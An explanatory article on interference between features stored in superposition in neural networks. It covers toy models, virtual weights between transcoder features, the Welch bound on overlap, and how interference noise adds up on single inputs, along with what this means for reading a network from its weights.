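# Interference between pairs of features in superposition: telling it apart from functional connections, and whether its sum matters

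## Features, shared dimensions and the weights between features

Interference between features is the crosstalk that arises when a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The properties have to share dimensions, so any part of the network that reads one also picks up traces of others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained network computes by taking it apart. Interference makes this harder because it leaves a connection between almost any two parts they examine, and many of those connections may do nothing useful.

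### Features as directions

A network's intermediate results are lists of numbers called activations. A list of 256 numbers is a point in 256-dimensional space, or equivalently a vector, the arrow from the origin to that point. A language model computes one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer.

A single neuron's activation often doesn't represent any one property of the input. Researchers have found neurons in vision models that respond cleanly to one thing, such as a curve, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such neurons seem rare in large language models, where a neuron is more likely to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions in activation space instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French, and the working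 assumption is that each feature corresponds to one direction. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and is present with strength x₁, feature 2 has direction W₂ and strength x₂, and so on, then the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … A feature of strength zero is inactive and adds nothing. The strength of the French feature may be a complicated function of the words in the text, since the assumption only requires that the strengths combine into activations through this sum.

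It is hard to say exactly what counts as a "property." Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and tentatively chose to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

The reading of a feature is the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If all the directions are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), each reading equals the feature's strength exactly. But a space of 256 dimensions has room for only 256 orthogonal directions, and a language model plausibly has far more than 256 features to represent. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not orthogonal. The overlap between two such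 directions is their inner product when each is scaled to length one.

The arrangement is worthwhile because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models have information about people with only modest public presences, who presumably come up in fewer than one token in a million. Two features that partly share a direction interfere with each other's readings only when at least one of them is active, which seldom happens if both are rare.

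Superposition often causes single neurons to respond to several features, but the two are not the same. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that rotating a set of perfectly orthogonal features away from the neuron axes also produces such neurons. They therefore define superposition in terms of the features themselves. The feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still recover each feature to a stated tolerance.

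### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five numbers into two and then restore them. The input x is a list of five feature strengths, each of which is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to two numbers, h = Wx, and restores it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The five columns of W are the feature directions, b is an adjustable offset for each feature (its bias), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error of the restored list, with errors on more important features weighted more heavily.

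At zero sparsity, when every feature is present on every input, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

If the five features of the pentagon have unit-length directions 72° apart and only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, their readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The first is correct and the others are interference, the contribution that an active feature makes to another's reading because their directions overlap. ReLU removes the two negative readings, but removing the two positive ones also requires a negative bias. With directions lengthened to about 1.2 and a bias of about −0.45, the neighbours read zero and feature 1 still reads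 about 1. However, smaller values are now read too low, so a feature of strength 0.5 reads about 0.28. The trained network makes a similar compromise, with a slight negative bias and slightly lengthened directions.

The filter works only while few features are active. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, again with unit directions and no bias, the output is only 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent. The decoder would therefore report the wrong feature. Two or more of the five features are present on about 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity and 26% at 80% sparsity, which is consistent with the network's switch to pairs of opposites, an arrangement less prone to this error.

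Superposition disappears without the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues trained a purely linear version and found that it always kept the most important features, as many as it had dimensions, and ignored the rest. For two features stored as opposites in one dimension, Shi and colleagues found that the best linear decoder recovers only half the variance of each, whereas a ReLU decoder approaches perfect recovery as the features become sparser.

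These results come from tiny networks trained on artificial data. Elhage and colleagues think superposition itself probably carries over to real models, but they are much less sure that the tidy geometry does.

### The residual stream, and where a list of features comes from

Most language models today are transformers, whose layers communicate through a shared vector called the residual stream. This vector is a natural bottleneck. Each layer reads from it and adds its output back into it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial representation and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likens the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

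The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that communicate through it, with hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Much of a transformer's computation happens in its MLP layers (blocks of ordinary neurons that work on one token at a time), and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and the later layers contain as many again. The stream also has no preferred axes. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so its individual coordinates don't indicate where the features are.

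The experimenter chooses the features in a toy model, but those of a trained language model aren't known in advance, so researchers estimate them with a second, sparse network. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct an activation vector from a large set of units, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of the units at zero on any one token. A transcoder has the same form but learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. In both networks, each unit serves as an estimated feature and has two vectors. Its input direction (the encoder vector) determines when the unit becomes active, and the unit then adds its output direction (the decoder vector) to the network's output.

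*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The versions trained for Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku had between 300,000 and 30 million features, with on the order of a hundred active per token. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right without being very confident.

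Such features are estimates, and some of the usual tests of their quality are weak. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions were kept close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. This uncertainty about the features also applies to everything below about the connections between them.

### Virtual weights

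An active source feature adds its output direction to the stream, scaled by how active it is. The input to a target feature in a later layer is the inner product of the stream with the target's input direction. Each unit of source activity therefore changes the target's input by a fixed amount, the inner product of the source's output direction with the target's input direction. This amount is called the virtual weight between the two features, and it has to be computed from the model's parameters. The source's effect on the target for a given model input, called the attribution, is the virtual weight times the source's activity on that input, so it varies from one model input to another.

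(Attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, add further routes between the same two features. Ameisen and colleagues sum over all the linear routes, holding fixed the pattern of which token attends to which. The direct route through the stream is enough here.)

Suppose the pentagon's five directions are the output directions of five source features that write into a two-dimensional stream. Suppose also that a later target feature should respond only to features 1 and 2. A natural choice for its input direction is the sum of those two features' output directions, (1.31, 0.95).

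| Source feature | Output direction | Intended weight | Virtual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.31 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 1 | 1.31 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | 0 | −0.50 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | 0 | −1.62 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0 | −0.50 |

For feature 1 the sum is 1 × 1.31 + 0 × 0.95 = 1.31, and the other rows work the same way. The target has roughly the weights it needs, plus unneeded weights from features 3, 4 and 5. The weight from feature 4, −1.62, is the largest of all in magnitude. No nonzero input direction could give features 3, 4 and 5 all a weight of zero, because it would have to be at right angles to three directions that together span the plane.

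The −1.62 weight from feature 4 does not change the target's output when feature 4 is active and features 1 and 2 are not, because the target's input is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. When features 4 and 1 are both active at full strength, the input is 1.31 − 1.62 = −0.31, so the target is zero when it should be active. If each feature is independently present on one input in ten, features 1 and 4 occur together on one input in a hundred.

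### Overlap is not a virtual weight

Overlap and virtual weight are both inner products and are easy to confuse. Overlap compares two features in the same space, such as features 1 and 4 above, whose overlap is −0.81. It is symmetric, and its ideal value for unrelated features is zero. A virtual weight is the inner product of a source feature's output direction and the input direction of a target feature further along. We can't know its ideal value in advance, because some targets should respond to some sources or be suppressed by them.

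The weight of −1.62 still comes from overlap between features, because it is the sum of feature 4's overlaps with features 1 and 2, which are −0.81 each. The target reads along directions that feature 4 partly shares, so feature 4 affects it too. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the term weight superposition for the general case, in which the features at both ends are in superposition and the connections between them therefore have to overlap too.

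Olah and colleagues also explain why the toy model invites the confusion. Its matrix WᵀW can be read as a table of overlaps between five features in the compressed space, or as a table of virtual weights from five input features to five output features in a small copying circuit. The numbers are the same either way because the copying network uses the same directions to write and to read. A perfect copy would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so any other value off the diagonal is clearly a by-product. In a language model, the correct weights aren't known in advance, so a researcher who finds a weight of −1.62 between two features cannot tell from the number alone whether it serves to suppress the target or is a by-product of fitting many features into too few dimensions.

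### Reading a network from its weights

Virtual weights appeal to researchers because they hold for every input. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the ambition as reading a network the way one reads a computer program. Ameisen and colleagues instead trace what happened on one prompt at a time. This largely avoids interference, since only the features active on that prompt are involved, and Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference was their primary motivation for working this way. But the resulting explanation covers only that prompt.

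Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of features would let researchers make claims about everything a model might do, including failures nobody had thought to test for. This hope of checking every feature and connection for danger is called enumerative safety. Olah called it vague and highly speculative in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). It also depends on the assumption that a complete list exists. An Alignment Forum essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argues that strong versions of such assumptions are probably untrue.

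Even with a perfect list of features, the useful claim would be about connections, for example that the features for deception take no part in certain circuits (groups of connected features that together carry out some computation). *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that trying to show a model has no feature for deceptive behaviour would not work, because a model that represents the world will also represent deception. But with unmodified virtual weights, the claim about circuits is false for practically any feature and any circuit, because nearly every pair of features has a nonzero weight.

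There are also very many pairs. Turner, Wu and Batson wrote out all the virtual weights of a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream, using 4,096 transcoder features, which raised the parameter count from 2.9 million to roughly 331 million. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which would make hundreds of trillions of pairs. Ameisen and colleagues examined the raw weights between their features and found them often harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts. They attributed this to interference.

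A claim that a dangerous feature plays no part in some circuit would have to be weakened to say that none of its connections to the circuit is functional, in the sense of improving the model's predictions, and that the remaining connections are too weak to matter. Supporting this claim requires finding out which virtual weights are functional, which can't be determined from their size alone, as feature 4 shows. It also requires finding out whether the other weights, even if each is negligible, can add up to a significant effect on some input. Olah and colleagues lean towards thinking that these other weights can be ignored for questions of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend), but they are not fully convinced. They suggest that the answer may determine whether it is possible at all to understand a network from its weights.

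## Why the table of weights between features is dense

In the pentagon example, feature 4 had a large unwanted weight to the target because its direction overlapped with those of features 1 and 2. Large overlaps are hard to avoid with five directions in a plane. A language model has thousands of dimensions, so each overlap can be small, but the total overlap has a minimum that depends only on the number of features and the number of dimensions. When many connections pass through the same matrix, these small overlaps can also add up to unwanted weights about as large as the intended ones.

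### The least possible overlap

Suppose n features have unit-length directions in d dimensions, where n is larger than d. Counting each feature's overlap with itself, there are n² overlaps, and their squares add up to at least n²/d.

To see why, let S be the d × d table whose entry in row a and column b is the product of a direction's a-th and b-th coordinates, summed over all n features. Expanding the squared overlaps and regrouping the terms shows that their sum equals the sum of the squared entries of S. Each direction has length one, so its squared coordinates add up to 1, and the d diagonal entries of S, which are sums of these squared coordinates, add up to n. The sum of squares of d numbers with a fixed total is smallest when the numbers are equal. Here each would be n/d, which gives d × (n/d)² = n²/d. The off-diagonal entries can only raise the sum, so the squared overlaps add up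 to at least n²/d.

The pentagon reaches this minimum. Its table S has 2.5 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so its squared overlaps add up to 2 × 2.5² = 12.5, which is 5²/2. The features' overlaps with themselves contribute 5, and the other 7.5 comes from the overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81 between different features. No other arrangement of five unit directions in a plane can make that 7.5 smaller.

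Leaving out the n self-overlaps and averaging over the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives the minimum for the typical (root-mean-square) overlap:

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, named after a 1974 result by L. R. Welch. It also applies to the largest overlap, which is never smaller than the typical one. Shi and colleagues note that a set of directions reaches the minimum only if S has the same number all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means that the features together cover every dimension evenly.

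*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that the bound still holds when a network reads features along different directions from the ones it used to write them, provided that each reading direction responds with strength 1 to its own feature. Without this condition, shrinking the reading directions could make the unwanted responses tiny. In the paper's example, three feature directions lie 120° apart, and shrinking the reading directions to a tenth or a twentieth of their length reduces the unwanted responses from 0.5 to at most 0.05. The wanted responses shrink by the same factors, so the ratio of unwanted to wanted responses is still one half. The bound therefore limits interference relative to the signal.

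### A million random directions

Random directions come close to the minimum typical overlap when features far outnumber dimensions. If we rotate the space so that one of two random directions lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical overlap is therefore 1/√d.

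Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical (root-mean-square) overlap of 1/64, or 0.0156. The Welch bound, which is the lowest typical overlap possible, is 0.01559 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions, so arranging the features carefully could reduce the overlap by only about 0.2%. Careful arrangement helps more when there are fewer features. With twice as many features as dimensions, the squared overlaps between different random directions add up to about twice the minimum.

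A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. Their overlaps follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0156, and practically none is exactly zero. About 1.4 billion pairs overlap by more than 0.047 (three standard deviations) and about 70 by more than 0.1. The largest overlap expected by chance is about 0.11. All of these are small compared with the pentagon's −0.81. Elhage and colleagues cite a mathematical result that the number of almost orthogonal directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so there is room for far more than a million.

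Each overlap is small, but each feature has a great many of them. A feature's squared overlaps with all the other features add up to at least 243 on average, compared with 1 for its overlap with itself. Its reading is usable only because nearly all the other features are inactive on any one input.

### The same total, spread differently

The Welch bound sets a minimum for the sum of the squared overlaps but does not determine how that sum is distributed among the pairs. Random directions give every pair a small share, while other arrangements could concentrate all of it in a few pairs.

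The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues tended towards the second arrangement. Their features often split into small groups, each in a subspace at right angles to the others. A group might be a pair of opposites in one dimension, a triangle or pentagon in two dimensions, or a tetrahedron in three. To find these groups, the researchers computed each feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. For unit-length directions, this is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all features, itself included. It equals 1/2 in a pair of opposites, 2/3 in a triangle, 2/5 in a pentagon and 3/4 in a tetrahedron, and the trained features' dimensionalities clustered at these fractions.

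Six features in three dimensions, for example, can form three pairs of opposites. Of the 15 possible pairs, 3 have an overlap of −1 and 12 have an overlap of zero, yet the total squared overlap is the minimum that the Welch bound allows. On a larger scale, a network could divide 4,096 dimensions into 256 mutually orthogonal groups of 16 and place about 3,900 features at random in each. Features in the same group would typically overlap by 0.25, sixteen times as much as before, while 99.6% of all pairs would not overlap at all. The root-mean-square overlap across the whole table would still be 0.0156.

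Borobia and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which several features share each of d orthogonal directions. This arrangement attains the minimum exactly, but no decoder can tell apart two features that share a direction.

Grouping reduces harm if the features within a group seldom occur together. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that always occurred together, the networks gave them orthogonal directions where possible. With two sets of ten such features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, and most of the overlap was between the sets. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions. Olah and colleagues found a similar pattern with two sets of 100 features that were never active together. The weights between the sets varied much more than those within a set and included some very large negative values.

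Overlap between features that occur together need not be harmful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) analyses features so strongly correlated that their joint variation fits into the available dimensions. The overlap between two such features reflects their correlation, and each adds to the other's reading in proportion to the variance they share. If text in French often mentions Paris, a positive overlap between the two features makes both readings stronger when both are present. Filtering interference with a ReLU also requires a direction of about unit length for every feature, so the total squared size of the weights grows with the number of features, which weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) discourages. A trained model may therefore use some of its overlaps, so not every overlap should be treated as noise. Random directions are best regarded as a baseline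 for the overlap that the shortage of dimensions would produce if the model did not arrange its features.

### Trained dictionaries against random ones

Some researchers have taken closeness to the Welch bound as evidence that training finds an efficient arrangement. Borobia and colleagues tested this by comparing trained sets of directions with random sets of the same shape. For each feature, they took the reading direction that responds with 1 to that feature and has the smallest sum of squared responses to the others. Their score is the average squared unwanted response over all pairs, divided by the square of the Welch bound, so its minimum is 1. Because the score uses these reading directions instead of the feature directions, random sets do well on it even with only a few features per dimension, where their raw squared overlaps would be well above the minimum.

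The score measures how unequal the features' leverages are. A feature's leverage h is between 0 and 1 and is low when other features crowd the same part of the space. The feature's smallest possible sum of squared unwanted responses is 1/h − 1. The leverages always add up to d, so the total of these sums is lowest when all leverages are equal. For example, two features with leverages of 0.5 each have a total of 1 + 1 = 2, while leverages of 0.25 and 0.75 give 3 + 0.33 = 3.33.

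Seven random sets of directions scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a set can reach the minimum without training. The 40 trained sets scored between 1.0055 and 1.2018, each worse than a random set of the same shape. They were 24 published sparse autoencoders and 16 output matrices from the MLP layers of another model, with 576 to 4,096 dimensions and 4.5 to 85.3 features per dimension. The difference is modest, since even the highest score corresponds to typical interference only about 10% above the minimum. The layer mattered more than the number of features. The highest score came from layer 17 of the language model Qwen3-8B, while that model's last layer scored 1.0178. For one layer of a different model, widening the dictionary from 5.3 to 85.3 features per dimension left the score between 1.067 and 1.075.

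The fitting procedure alone might have caused this unevenness. To check, Borobia and colleagues compared two series of published autoencoders, one trained on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and the other on an untrained copy with random weights. At all ten layers, the autoencoders for the untrained copy scored lower, between 1.0038 and 1.0065. This suggests that the excess comes from what the model represents, although the comparison covers only one pair of models. The calculation also included any units that never become active, which have directions but don't affect the model.

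Another calculation gave, for each set of directions, a number of simultaneously active features at which there is certain to be some feature that no linear test can detect correctly on every input. This number was 4 to 40 lower for the trained sets than for random ones. It guarantees a failure only for the worst feature on the worst input, so it does not predict how often a linear test fails in ordinary use.

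The training objective can have a much larger effect on the score. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks with up to 400 dimensions. Networks trained to minimise squared error scored between 18.6 and 32.3, which the researchers attribute to feature directions of very unequal length. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, scored between 1.0001 and 1.0006. The directions in the published dictionaries were rescaled to unit length before scoring, so differences in length could not affect their scores.

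None of these scores measures how the overlaps are spread over the pairs. The stacked copies of one basis and a set of opposite pairs both score exactly 1, even though almost all overlaps in each are zero. So we can't tell from these scores whether the features of a large model form orthogonal groups.

### Connections overlap as well

The numbers so far describe overlaps between features in one space, but the interference on a virtual weight depends on overlaps at both of its ends. Olah worked this out in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*.

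Suppose a much larger network has a separate dimension for every feature and only the connections it needs between two layers. (These ideal weights give one way to define what counts as interference.) Compressing both layers gives the source features directions u₁, u₂, … in d dimensions and the target features directions v₁, v₂, … in another d dimensions, so a single d × d matrix must carry all the connections. Adding w times the tensor product of vᵢ and uⱼ to this matrix stores a connection of strength w from source j to target i. The tensor product is the d × d grid formed by multiplying every entry of vᵢ by every entry of uⱼ. When source j is active, the matrix then outputs w times the direction of target i.

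Reading the weight between another source l and another target k also picks up part of this stored connection. The amount is

w × (overlap of uⱼ and uₗ) × (overlap of vᵢ and vₖ).

The interference between two connections is the overlap of their sources times the overlap of their targets. If the connections share a source, the source overlap is 1, so the interference equals the overlap of their targets, typically 0.0156 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. If they share neither a source nor a target, the interference is typically about 0.0156², or 1/4,096. If their sources or their targets are orthogonal, the interference is zero, so a network with orthogonal groups of features would have many virtual weights of exactly zero.

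An interference of 1/4,096 is negligible for two connections, but the matrix holds millions. Suppose there are n = 1,000,000 features in each layer and each target needs k = 10 sources, all with strength w. The matrix then holds nk = 10 million connections. Each of them contributes a random amount, positive or negative, of typical size w/d to the virtual weight between any given source and target. Random contributions partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of their number, and the noise on a virtual weight has a standard deviation of about

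w × √(nk) / d = w × 3,162 / 4,096 = 0.77w.

The roughly twenty connections that share a source or target with this pair each contribute more than the others, but together they raise the figure by less than 0.01w. Nearly all the noise comes from connections that involve neither feature.

The matrix has d² entries, about 16.8 million, so the noise relative to w is the square root of the ratio of connections to entries. The noise is small when the matrix has many more entries than connections, but as the number of connections approaches the number of entries, the noise on every virtual weight approaches the size of an intended weight.

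### Why size does not separate them

With noise of 0.77w, functional weights vary around w and interference weights around zero, so their ranges overlap heavily and about one functional weight in ten has the wrong sign. Functional weights are also harder to pick out because they make up only 10 million of the 10¹² entries in the table of virtual weights. A researcher who keeps only the weights above some cut-off would on average find the following.

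| Cut-off | Functional weights above it | Interference weights above it |
|---|---|---|
| w | 5 million | 98 billion |
| 2w | 980,000 | 4.8 billion |
| 3w | 48,000 | 51 million |

Raising the cut-off improves the ratio of functional to interference weights but discards almost all the functional ones. At a cut-off of 3w, fewer than 1 in 200 functional weights remain, and interference weights still outnumber those by about a thousand to one.

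A cut-off can work when connections are scarce. If the same matrix held only 168,000 connections among 16,800 features, the noise would be 0.1w, and a cut-off of 0.6w would misclassify only a handful of the 280 million entries.

Which of these cases is closer to a real model depends partly on how many parameters encode the connections. An MLP layer with four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions has 4d² input weights, about 67 million for d = 4,096. If the target features are spread over those neurons at random, the noise falls from 0.77w to 0.39w, but about a thousand interference weights would still exceed w for every functional weight that does. If every target's input direction could instead be set freely as the sum of its ten sources' directions, as in the pentagon example, the noise would be only w × √(10/4,096), about 0.05w, and sorting by size would separate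 functional weights from interference. But a million freely chosen input directions would take about 4 billion parameters, about sixty times as many as the layer's input weights.

The estimate also assumes that connections add up in the matrix, which Olah and colleagues doubt. They consider a network that must double two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension. Under the tensor-product rule, each connection adds 2 to the stored weight, because the features' overlaps of −1 at the input and output multiply to +1. The matrix would then hold a weight of 4, but a single weight of 2 doubles both features. They suggest that the combined weight may sometimes be closer to the maximum of the separate weights than to their sum. Olah had remarked in Anthropic's 2023 note that interference between connections can be constructive. A trained network could therefore have less noise than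 0.77w if its feature directions let connections share weights. But functional weights in a real model vary in strength, and those much weaker than w would be lost even in this lower noise.

In the small trained models studied so far, a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is interference or a functional connection. Olah and colleagues point to a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) in an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model. Its weights to tokens that plausibly belong in base64 text overlapped in size with its weights to tokens that don't. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found helpful and harmful weights at every size in a one-layer transformer. The weights from the token "IN" to all possible next tokens roughly followed a bell curve, and few of the most useful connections were among the largest weights. Sorting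 by size still had some use, since the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text did help the model.

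## How interference adds up on a single input

The table of virtual weights covers every pair of features, but only the features active on an input can cause interference on that input. The total interference depends on how many features are active, how strong they are, and whether their overlaps tend to cancel.

### The noise on one reading

Let a_j be the strength of feature j on some input, and let g_ij be the overlap between features i and j. The reading of feature i is its own strength plus the interference:

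reading of i = a_i + Σ a_j g_ij,

where the sum runs over all the other features j. Every term with a_j = 0 vanishes. If k features are active, the sum has at most k terms, even if the dictionary contains millions of features.

Suppose the directions are random and every active feature has strength 1. Each term is then as likely to be positive as negative and has a typical size of 1/√d. The variances of independent terms add, so the variance of the sum is k/d and its typical size is √(k/d). For k = 200 active features in d = 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.22, or 22% of an active feature's reading.

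The dictionary size n does not appear in this formula. In a dictionary of a million features, the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others add up to about 243, but only one in 5,000 of those features is active. The active ones contribute about 243/5,000 = 0.049, whose square root is again 0.22.

The 200 active features form only 19,900 of the dictionary's 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. Another 200 million pairs join an active feature to an inactive one, and these give the inactive features nonzero readings.

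If the active features differ in strength, the sum of their squared strengths replaces k. One feature of strength 10 therefore causes as much noise as 100 features of strength 1.

Noise in virtual weights adds up the same way, because a target's input is the sum of each active source's strength times its virtual weight. In the earlier example of a matrix holding 10 million connections of strength w, each virtual weight had noise of 0.77w. With 200 active sources, the noise on a target's input is 0.77w × √200, or about 11w, which is more than the target would receive if all ten of its proper sources were active. If the target's input direction is instead exactly the sum of its ten sources' directions, the noise on each weight is only 0.05w, but 200 active sources still produce a total of 0.7w. Weights that are individually negligible can therefore add up to most of a functional weight on an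 ordinary input.

### False activations

Suppose a later layer treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. With 200 active features, 0.5 is 2.26 times the typical noise, and normally distributed noise exceeds that level about 1.2% of the time. About 12,000 of the million inactive features would therefore pass the threshold, sixty times the number that are really active. This false-positive count depends steeply on k, the number of active features.

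| Active features | Typical noise | Inactive features reading above 0.5 | Active features reading below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | practically none | practically none |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 | practically none |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 | practically none |
| 200 | 0.22 | 12,000 | 2 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 55,000 | 22 |

We can also ask how many features may be active before some inactive feature reads as strongly as an active one. The chance that bell-curve noise exceeds t times its typical size is less than e^(−t²/2). Among n inactive features, the expected number above this level is therefore less than n × e^(−t²/2), which falls to 1 at t = √(2 ln n). For a million features, this is 5.26. The largest false reading is then about 5.26 × √(k/d), and it stays below 1 if

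k < d / (2 ln n).

For d = 4,096 and n = 1,000,000, the limit is 148 active features. It depends only weakly on dictionary size and would still be 119 with 30 million features.

This limit is generous because it compares the largest false reading with the full strength of an active feature. Active features have noise too, so a threshold just under 1 would miss nearly half of them. Moving the threshold to 0.5 divides the limit by four, to 37. The derivation also assumes random directions, equal strengths and an input that wasn't chosen to produce large interference. A limit that held for every possible input would be much lower. If the largest overlap is 0.11 and all the interfering terms might have the same sign, it would allow only four other active features, because a fifth could push the total above 0.5.

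The limit applies to reading each feature separately with a fixed direction. Shi and colleagues contrast this with sparse optimisation, which looks for a small set of features that jointly explain the whole activation vector. With suitable directions, it recovers any combination of k out of n features exactly if the number of dimensions is some constant times k ln(n/k). For 200 active features out of a million, k ln(n/k) is about 1,700, so 4,096 dimensions may well be enough. The 12,000 false activations therefore don't mean that the vector lacks the information about which features are active. But an ordinary MLP layer is closer to reading each feature separately, because each neuron takes one inner product and applies a fixed nonlinear function.

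### What a ReLU with a negative bias removes

The ReLU and negative bias that filtered interference in the pentagon example also reduce it here. With 200 active features, the squared noise on the million readings adds up to about 49,000. A bias of −0.5 followed by a ReLU reduces this to about 130, because it sets most inactive features' readings to exactly zero and the remaining 12,000 exceed the threshold by only 0.08 on average.

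The bias also lowers the readings of the active features by 0.5 each, which adds about 60 to the squared error. The total is about 190, barely better than the 200 from outputting zero for every feature. Filtering works far better when fewer features are active. With 25 active features, almost no noise passes the threshold, so the network can double the filtered readings to bring active features back to about 1. The total squared error is then about 0.6, compared with 25 for outputting zero.

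Another option is a function that passes readings above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, which avoids weakening the active features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) suggests functions of this kind for sparse autoencoders and cites early evidence that one of them outperforms the ReLU. But such a function also passes false activations at full size. In the example with 200 active features, the squared errors from false activations would add up to about 4,000 instead of 130, so the function helps only when the noise is already well below the threshold.

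These filters deal with alternating interference, in which one of two overlapping features is active and the other is not. A threshold can return the inactive feature's reading to zero, its correct value. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are active, and a threshold can't correct it. A reading of 1.2 could come from a feature of strength 1.2, or from a feature of strength 1 plus 0.2 of interference from other active features. With 200 active features, each active feature's reading has an error of about 0.22 that no choice of bias removes.

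Shi and colleagues calculate the exact expected error from simultaneous interference between two features stored as opposites in one dimension. Each feature is independently present, at strength 1, with probability p. A ReLU decoder recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur, they cancel and the decoder outputs zero for both, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always outputting zero for the other gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 for sharing the dimension and 0.1 for dropping a feature. Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, because simultaneous interference is rare for sparse features, even though it causes a larger error when it happens.

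Interference between several active features can also destroy information completely. Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, have overlaps of −0.5, so a ReLU recovers any single active feature exactly. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions add up to zero. The activation vector is then the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

A network can also turn positive interference into negative interference, which a ReLU removes without needing a bias. Shi and colleagues describe this in an experiment by Elhage and colleagues, in which a small network learned to output the absolute values of its input features using fewer neurons than features. One neuron excited an unrelated output, but another inhibited that output on the same inputs. The total was negative, so the output's ReLU set it to zero.

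Large weights and negative biases are therefore a possible sign of superposition in a trained model. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Statistics on the weights suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest, though this evidence is indirect because it relies on toy models to connect weights with superposition. Many neurons in the early layers responded to large collections of unrelated phrases, and the models represented a compound such as "social security" by a combination of such neurons.

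### When the overlaps follow the data

The estimate √(k/d) holds when the terms of the sum have unrelated signs, even if the features are not independent. If a model assigned directions at random, without regard to the data, the 200 features active in a passage about football would produce noise of 0.22, like any other 200. But the same features would be active in the next passage about football, so the same readings would be wrong in the same way.

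The estimate fails when training makes the features' directions depend on which features occur together. If the active features overlap with feature i by m on average, their contributions add up to k × m instead of partly cancelling. With 200 active features in 4,096 dimensions, an average overlap of 0.0011 shifts the reading by 0.22, as much as the random noise. A typical overlap between random directions is fourteen times as large as that average. An average overlap of 0.005 shifts the reading by 1, the full strength of an active feature.

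This shift can produce a false activation if feature i is absent, but it strengthens the correct reading if feature i is present. For example, suppose two features are always present together at the same strength a, and a network stores both along a single direction with length 1/√2. Each feature then reads exactly a, with 0.5a from its own contribution and 0.5a from the other feature's interference.

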